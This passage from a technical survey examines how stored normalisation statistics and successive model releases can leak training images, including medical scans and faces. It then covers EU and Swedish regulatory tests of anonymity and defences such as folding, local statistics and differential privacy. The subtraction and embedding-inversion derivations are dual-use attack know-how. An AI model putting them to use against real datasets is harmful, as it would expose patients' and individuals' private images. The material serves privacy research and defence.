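Subtracting 2.5² leaves 0.6, the variance within the new image. Two releases can therefore give the statistics of one image in a dataset of any size, limited only by rounding error. In single precision, storing a mean near 0.5 can introduce an error of about 0.00000003. Comparing the two releases enlarges this error to roughly 0.00003 for a thousand images and 0.03 for a million.

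Both releases must come from the same network, because changing the weights changes the activations of every image. The attacker must also know or guess n. If the organisation added 100 images between releases, the subtraction gives the average over those 100.

Someone who had two successive versions of Tong and colleagues' moving average and knew the update weight could isolate the latest task's statistics, just as a federated server can isolate a batch's. The adapted network changes between tasks, so the result would be inexact for most blocks. But the layer that turns image patches into tokens stays frozen, so the patch tokens entering the first block remain comparable. If a task contained only one patient's scans, the isolated statistics would be for that patient. The method does not require its user to publish either version of the average.

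Successive versions of a model can reveal training images even without stored statistics. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reconstruction attacks, including Updates-Leak, in which the attacker sees a model's outputs before and after an update. The attacker trains many imitation models on similar data, updates them, and learns to reconstruct the images used in an update from the change in outputs.

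### Keeping patch positions

The following derivation shows when separate means for each patch position reveal the average training image, or even a single training image. It does not come from a published study, and no experiment has tested it on a real record.

Let pⱼ be the pixel values of the patch at position j. A standard vision transformer multiplies them by a matrix E, adds a bias b, and adds a learned term eⱼ that marks the position. The token that enters the first block is

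tⱼ = E pⱼ + b + eⱼ

Every step is linear, and b and eⱼ are the same for all images. The mean token over the training images is therefore what the network would compute from the mean patch:

mean tⱼ = E (mean pⱼ) + b + eⱼ

If E has an inverse, anyone with the model file can solve for the mean patch:

mean pⱼ = E⁻¹ (mean tⱼ − b − eⱼ)

Repeating this for all 196 positions gives the average training image. If the record covers only one image, the result is that image.

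In a small example, each patch has two pixels, p₁ and p₂. The matrix E turns them into their sum and difference, and the bias and position term together add 0.1 to the first entry and 0.3 to the second. Two images have the patches (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.8) at the same position. Their tokens are (0.9, −0.1) and (1.3, −0.1), so the stored mean is (1.1, −0.1). Subtracting the known terms gives (1.0, −0.4). Half the sum of these two numbers is 0.3 and half their difference is 0.7, so the average patch is (0.3, 0.7).

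The derivation depends on three conditions, the first of which is that the embedding E is invertible. This requires a token to have at least as many entries as a patch has pixel values. In ViT-B/16 both numbers are 768. The standard ViT-S has 384 entries per token, so its record would give half as many equations as unknowns, and an attacker would have to rely on assumptions about natural images for the rest. Even a square matrix can be so close to non-invertible that rounding errors make the result inaccurate, which might explain why Tong and colleagues had trouble inverting this layer in CLIP.

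The attacker must also know the bias and position terms, which are normally in the model file. There must be no normalisation between the embedding and the first block, but CLIP's image encoder has a layer normalisation there. It divides each token by its own spread, so the mean of the normalised tokens no longer determines the mean image. A single image loses less information, because normalisation removes only two numbers per token, its mean and its spread.

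For aligned passport photographs of one person, the average image would be a recognisable portrait. The stored standard deviations add information when there are very few images. With one image, they are all zero, so the attacker knows that the mean is the image. With two, each token entry equals the mean plus the standard deviation in one image and the mean minus it in the other, so the attacker only has to work out which image has which value.

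Storing statistics separately for each position is most dangerous when successive versions of the record are released. If one version covers n images and the next covers the same images plus one more, the subtraction gives every token of the new image, and inverting the embedding gives its pixels. Under the three conditions, this would reconstruct the image exactly, apart from rounding, without a search or an image prior.

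When the statistics are pooled over positions, the same algebra recovers only an average patch, not the full image. For one photograph, this patch has 768 values, compared with 150,528 in the full image, and shows little more than the overall colour and some repeated texture. Later blocks still provide other statistics of the photograph, but these are not linear in its pixels, so an attacker would need to search for an image that matches them.

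Tong and colleagues probably store pooled values. Luo and colleagues keep the positions separate, but the derivation applies directly only to the tokens entering the first block. If they start recording at that block's output, their data would be better protected than one would expect from the number of stored values.

### Experiments with small training sets

Two studies from 2025 tested how much a trained model reveals about individual images when the training set is small.

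*Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) describes an attack on classifiers adapted to a new task using 10 to 40 images. The developer takes a large pretrained network, replaces its final layer, and trains only the new part. The attacker knows the finished network's weights, the training procedure, and the number and kind of training images, but none of the images themselves.

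The attack relies on the fact that each training image changes a final-layer neuron's weights by a multiple of that image's features. After training on ten images, the weights are roughly their random starting values plus a weighted sum of ten feature vectors. Maciazek and Allison trained 2.56 million imitation classifiers on known images, then trained a separate network to reconstruct one of a classifier's training images from its weights. Training that network took up to 72 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

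Maciazek and Allison counted a reconstruction as successful if its pixels were close enough to some image in the training set. This measure alone would be misleading. Suppose the attacker ignores the weights and always produces the same generic face, which is close enough to 5% of all faces. It would match at least one of 10 training images 40% of the time, and at least one of 40 images 87% of the time. They therefore also measured the false-positive rate, which is how often a reconstruction matched an image in an unrelated training set of the same size.

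The table gives the success rate when they set the threshold so that the false-positive rate was 1%:

| Classifier | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| One person's face (CelebA) | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The face classifier learned to recognise one person. In the set of 10 training images, one showed that person and nine showed other people, and the attack targeted that person's image. A success rate of 38.5% with so few false matches is strong evidence of reconstruction. In the set of 40, four images showed the person, and the attack mostly failed by this measure because it tended to produce a generic face.

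The attack can work without perfect knowledge of the data. When Maciazek and Allison trained the reconstruction network on CIFAR-100 images and attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 10 images, the attack succeeded 17.1% of the time at a false-positive rate of 4.4%. Training the classifier under differential privacy, which limits one example's influence on the result, could stop the attack, but it lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points with 10 training images and by slightly over 10 points with 40.

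The attack used trained weights rather than stored statistics, but it is still relevant to class-wise feature statistics, because the mean of a class with one image is that image's feature vector. That vector should be easier to invert than the weights, which also depend on their random starting values and the other training images, although the study did not test this. The results are much less informative about layer-input statistics pooled over a large dataset.

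Wen and colleagues give a more reassuring result for DeepInversion, which does use running statistics. They attacked face networks trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 CelebA images and used the similarity score SSIM to compare each synthetic image with the most similar training image of the same class. Coverage is the share of training images that were the closest match for at least one synthetic image:

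| Training images | Memorisation score | SSIM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.118 | 42% |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.153 | 22% |

The memorisation score estimates how much the network's accuracy on an image depends on having trained on it. When trained on 1,000 images, the network memorised its training set completely, but DeepInversion's images had an average SSIM of only 0.1 with the closest originals. Its coverage of 100% is weak evidence that it recovered training images, because an older attack, MI-Face, also reached 100% with an SSIM of 0.014. This may be because each person had a single training image, in which case any picture made for that person would count as a match.

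None of the ten attacks reconstructed a dataset exactly, and coverage generally fell as the training set grew. Wen and colleagues conclude that current attacks mostly capture what the images have in common. Their measures do not include a false-positive rate, so even the closest matches might be coincidences. DeepInversion failed at 1,000 images, but that does not show what would happen at 10, or with an attack that uses successive releases.

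### How regulators judge anonymity

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Whether it covers the use of a trained model therefore depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. In September 2024 the Irish privacy authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps countries apply the GDPR consistently.

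The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that national authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical inference, must be "insignificant". The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. The authority must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

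Tong and colleagues' argument from compression would carry little weight under this test. The EDPB writes that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, even if these differ from the original data. It also says that membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios, so showing that nobody can reconstruct an image might not be enough. Owners have to document their case, which can include evidence that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks, but Soufleri and colleagues' visual comparison does not provide such evidence.

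The opinion concerns trained models and does not discuss running statistics separately. An authority would assess them together with the weights, which can by themselves reveal whether an image was in the training data. A separate file of layer-input statistics is not a model, but the GDPR's general definition of personal data still applies to it. Statistics pooled over a million varied photographs would probably not be personal data, but a mean feature vector for each named employee almost certainly would be, because it relates to an identified person and is meant to represent that person's face. Subtracting two published means takes seconds on any computer, so an authority could hardly dismiss it as an unlikely method of identification.

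Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, considered a real project before the EDPB's opinion. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to use federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY's *English Summary* of its 2023 review concludes that there appeared to be a legal basis for each provider to train on its own patients' data. However, it would be "possible, albeit cumbersome" for one provider to obtain personal data from the other through membership inference or model inversion. IMY therefore considered that sharing the local models to combine them would disclose personal data, which Swedish secrecy rules generally restrict in healthcare. It added that the same conclusion might not apply to other forms of federated learning.

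IMY reached this view through legal analysis rather than by attacking a model trained on patient data. According to IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), a set of presentation slides, the project used no real personal data. The prediction task used tables of patient information instead of images. Valadi and colleagues report that, as a result of the review, the project was not extended. They add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided its users assess the specific risks.

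The two authorities may also have set different thresholds. IMY treated a cumbersome attack as sufficient for disclosure, whereas the EDPB asks whether the likelihood is insignificant given the means people would reasonably use. Maciazek and Allison's attack shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. It needs millions of imitation classifiers, but these are small and quick to train, and the rest takes three days on a consumer graphics card.

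The law may change, because the EU is negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person. As of October, the negotiations that will decide the final text were still to come, so for now the EDPB's test rests on the same definition as in 2024.

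## Ways to limit what the statistics reveal

An owner who must show that a model is anonymous can change the contents of the model file instead of relying on averaging. The simplest changes affect only the running statistics and leave the trained filters unchanged.

### Folding the statistics into the filters

Since a batch-normalisation layer reduces to y = ax + b in inference mode, a developer can fold it into the convolution before it, which is also linear. If the convolution has filter weights w and bias c, and the layer has running mean m and running variance v, the folded convolution has

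w′ = aw

b′ = β + a(c − m)

where a = γ / √(v + ε). Engineers often do this to make a finished network faster. The outputs stay the same apart from rounding, so folding costs no accuracy. Further training becomes harder, because the folded network has no normalisation layers.

The table shows one filter with two different sets of statistics, taking c as 0 and ignoring ε:

| | First network | Second network |
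|---|---|---|
| Filter weights | 0.8, −0.4 | 0.8, −0.4 |
| γ and β | 1.5 and 0.4 | 1 and −0.1 |
| Running mean | 2 | 1 |
| Running variance | 9 | 4 |
| Folded weights | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.4, −0.2 |
| Folded bias | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The folded values are identical, so nobody can read the running mean, the running variance, γ or β from them.

This protection fails if the reader already has the original learned parameters. Suppose a hospital takes the first network from a public source, freezes w, γ and β, and updates only the running statistics on its own scans. If a weight has gone from 0.8 to 0.4, then a = 0.5. Since γ is 1.5, the standard deviation is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, and the running mean is (0.4 + 0.6) / 0.5 = 2.

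Even without the original parameters, an attacker can pass images similar to the training data through the folded network and measure the statistics again. Haroush and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 photographs fit the running statistics of a CIFAR-10 network as well as its own training images did. Folding would therefore barely hinder DeepInversion on ordinary photographs. It would give more protection to unusual images that an attacker cannot easily find. Folding would not affect membership tests based on the loss.

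### Recomputing the statistics on other images

A developer who wants to keep the normalisation layers can recompute their statistics on public images, with the rest of the network fixed. Anyone who has the weights and the public images could compute the same values, so the new statistics reveal nothing about the private training images beyond what the weights reveal.

Synthetic images would also work, unless they come from DeepInversion. DeepInversion's images match the private statistics, so recomputing the statistics on them would largely restore the values the owner wanted to remove.

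The loss in accuracy depends on how well the new images match those the network will process. Besnier and colleagues provide indirect evidence from classifiers they trained on generated pictures. Switching to statistics from real photographs raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.8 percentage points across four versions of their method. This suggests that statistics from the wrong kind of image can lower accuracy by several points, even if the images look realistic. However, the filters were also trained on generated pictures, so the loss could be different for a network trained on real ones.

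Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent*, record the covariances of each layer's activations on a public dataset about 1% as large as the private one, and use them to choose better training steps. They argue that this works because natural images share edges, textures and smooth colours, which dominate the covariances. If so, replacing a model's running statistics with ones computed from public images should reduce accuracy only slightly for ordinary photographs. But an attacker could also use public images to estimate the original values.

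### Keeping the statistics local in federated learning

Clients in federated learning can withhold their running statistics from the server, which may also improve accuracy. If a channel has a mean of 0 on one hospital's scanner and 4 on another's, the average of 2 matches neither hospital's data.

Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues (2020), in *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets*, introduced SiloBN, in which clients share γ and β but keep their running means and variances. They trained networks to find tumours in small sections of lymph-node slides, using one dataset from two hospitals and another from five. The table gives the average AUC, here the probability that the network scores a tumour section above a healthy one:

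| Training | Two hospitals | Five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone, with batch normalisation | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Federated averaging, with batch normalisation | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SiloBN | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Federated averaging, without batch normalisation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| All images in one place, with batch normalisation | 0.94 | 0.87 |

SiloBN matched training on the combined data, but removing batch normalisation worked about as well. Andreux and colleagues caution that their network was shallower than standard ones and that its good results without batch normalisation are not entirely realistic. With SiloBN, a hospital that joins later must first compute its own statistics from a batch of its images.

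FedBN, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FedBN*, introduced, also keeps γ and β local. These are some of its accuracy results:

| Client's data | Training alone | Federated averaging | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product photographs | 54.9% | 54.1% | 63.0% |
| Photographs from a DSLR camera | 78.7% | 66.9% | 83.1% |
| Quick drawings | 73.1% | 56.1% | 71.3% |
| Brain scans, New York University | 58.0% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
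| Brain scans, University of Michigan | 64.3% | 70.7% | 68.6% |

FedBN beat federated averaging for most clients, though not for the Michigan hospital, and the client with drawings did better by training alone. (The brain-scan network received measures of connectivity between brain regions instead of images.)

Both groups expect attacks to be harder when the server lacks these statistics, but neither measured the effect. The server still receives the other weight updates, and it can estimate the missing statistics from other images, as in the proxy attack of Valadi and colleagues. Each client's own finished model also contains that client's local statistics, so publishing the model would disclose them.

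Clients can hide their individual contributions with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all updates. Huang and colleagues point out in their study of gradient inversion that the server can still attack the sum. But the statistics would be much less specific. If 100 clients each take one step on a batch of eight images, the server could recover only statistics averaged over 800 images.

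### Why batch normalisation conflicts with private training

None of these measures limits what the weights reveal. BNReg, the penalty that Doan and colleagues proposed, reduces memorisation but guarantees nothing about any one image. Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set of results S,

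Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy parameter in differential privacy, not the small constant in batch normalisation, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is negligible, adding one photograph to the training data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. When ε = 8, the limit is about 2,981 times, which is a weak theoretical guarantee.

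The usual procedure, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise. Replacing one example can change the sum by at most 2C, so a known amount of noise can hide the change.

This argument fails with batch normalisation because each image affects how the layer normalises the others. Suppose four images have the values 1, 2, 3 and 2 in one channel. The layer turns the first three values into −1.41, 0 and 1.41. If the fourth image has the value 10 instead, the first three become −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28. Replacing one image can therefore change every gradient in a batch of B images, and the sum could change by up to 2BC. For this reason, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, call batch normalisation incompatible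 with DP-SGD.

The running statistics also need protection, since they are part of the published model. Davody, Adelani and colleagues (2020), in *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training*, considered adding noise to them at every step. If the layer limits activations to C′ and the batch has L images, one image can change the mean by up to C′/L and the variance by up to about 3C′²/L. Adding enough noise to hide changes of that size drastically reduced accuracy.

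One method avoids storing running statistics. It adds 128 public images to every training batch and normalises with the statistics of the combined batch, but computes the loss only on the private images. After training, the network processes each new image together with the same 128 public images, so it needs no stored statistics from private data.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 69.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 67.0% with either layer normalisation or no normalisation.

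Davody and colleagues state that their method causes no additional privacy loss, but this is doubtful for training. Their algorithm passes all the private images in a batch through the network together, so each one still affects how the layer normalises the others. Combining each private image separately with the public images would avoid this, but would require far more computation.

### Group normalisation and recent results

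Private training usually avoids the problem by using group normalisation, which divides an image's channels into groups and normalises each group using only that image. Like layer normalisation, it stores no statistics. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that group normalisation was the most common choice among studies that reported their normalisation method.

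In a test by Mokhtari and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with ε = 3, group normalisation, a substitute for batch normalisation, raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 55.2% to as much as 66.5%.

Differentially private training still lowers accuracy a lot when a network starts from random weights. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reports 38.1% accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 8, compared with 32.4% for an earlier DP-SGD result and 39.2% for the best result it lists. A ResNet-50 trained without privacy protection reaches about 76%.

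Pretraining on public images reduces the cost. The table gives results with ε = 8 for networks that had first learned from ImageNet without privacy. The first two rows come from Hudişteanu and colleagues and the third from Mokhtari and colleagues:

| Network and private dataset | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| DeiT-Base, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 83.6% | 90.5% |
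| Wide ResNet, retinal photographs (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The small gap for retinal photographs is misleading, because the best non-private method that Mokhtari and colleagues list for this dataset has an AUC of 0.95. Without public pretraining, none of their private networks exceeded 0.68. CIFAR-10 is much more like ImageNet than medical images are, so results on it probably understate how much performance a hospital would lose by training privately.

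*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training from random weights with ε = 4, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier method. The procedure randomises the network's predicted probabilities during training and treats the labels as public. Its guarantee is weaker than DP-SGD's, which covers both images and labels, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

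Privacy risk also varies between groups. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, ran the membership test LiRA on classifiers of celebrity faces. In ordinary training, members of the most exposed group were about ten times as easy to identify as training data as those of the least exposed. Differentially private training with a small ε reduced the risk for the most exposed group but also lowered accuracy.

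### Adding noise to stored layer-input statistics

Differentially private training protects a network's weights and anything computed from them alone, but not statistics that the owner later computes by passing private images through the network. Noise must therefore be added to layer-input statistics separately. The following calculation applies the standard Gaussian mechanism to them and is not from a published experiment.

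Suppose an owner records the channel means of a ViT-B/16, pooled over patch positions. Each image then gives 9,216 channel averages. Using public images, the owner first shifts and scales each channel so that its averages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The averages for one private image form a vector x, which the owner clips to length C:

clipped x = x × min(1, C / ‖x‖₂)

The stored mean is the sum of the clipped vectors divided by the number of images n. Replacing one image removes a vector of length at most C and adds another, so the mean moves by at most 2C/n. For ε below 1, it is enough to add Gaussian noise to each value with standard deviation

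s = (2C/n) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Take the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001. The square root is then 5.30. A vector of 9,216 values with standard deviation 1 has a typical length of √9,216 = 96, so let C be 96:

s = (192 / 50,000) × 5.30 / 0.5 = 0.041

This noise is roughly as large as the random error of an average over 600 images. Yin and colleagues' student models did almost as well with statistics from 100 images as with running statistics, so this much noise would probably do little harm to image synthesis.

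The record must also include variances. The owner can add each channel's average squared activation to the vector, scaled in the same way, and later subtract the squared mean to get the variance. This doubles the vector's length to 18,432 entries, which raises C to 136 and s to 0.058. Some noised variances may be negative, and the owner has to replace those with a small positive number. This step uses only noised values, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

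Noise of this size would prevent anyone from recovering one image's value by subtracting successive releases. With two means over about 50,000 images, the calculation multiplies the noise by roughly 70,000, to about 4,000, while the value itself usually lies between −3 and 3.

Small datasets need much more noise, because s is inversely proportional to n. With 1,000 images, s would be 2.9, almost three times the normal variation between images. Keeping the 197 positions separate would multiply s by another 14. Class-wise feature statistics also have this problem. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so even the mean of 512 features for one class would need noise of about 0.96.

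The guarantee also applies to each image rather than each person. Someone with 50 photographs in the dataset could move the mean 50 times as far, so hiding that person would take 50 times as much noise.

The limit of 2C/n assumes that replacing an image leaves the network unchanged. This is true of a frozen public encoder but not of a network trained on the same images, because replacing one image would change the weights and therefore the activations for every other image. If that training was also differentially private, the owner can add its ε and δ to those of the statistics.

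Continual learning requires a new record after each task. Suppose the 50,000 images arrive in ten equal tasks and the encoder stays frozen. If each record covers only the newest 5,000 images, no image appears in more than one record, so every record can use ε = 0.5. Each record then has noise of 0.58, which averaging all ten reduces to 0.18.

If each record instead covers all the images so far, the earliest images appear in all ten records. The simplest accounting adds up the ε and δ values, so each record gets a tenth of the total ε and δ, and the last record has noise of 0.62. With more precise accounting, such as that of Li and colleagues, the noise grows with the square root of the number of releases, which would give roughly 0.18.

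Neither Tong and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues alter the statistics they store. Mokhtari and colleagues provide a close precedent for adding noise. They added it to the mean and variance of each feature over the training set, then normalised the features with the noisy values. Their features came from fixed filters or a frozen CLIP encoder, so replacing a training image could not change the network that produced them.

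Noised statistics can remain useful for classification. With fixed filters, they gave 68.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly better than group normalisation. With CLIP features and a linear classifier, they raised the AUC on retinal photographs from 0.67 to 0.72, but with a two-layer classifier on chest X-rays, they lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.80. These experiments did not use the noised statistics to synthesise images.
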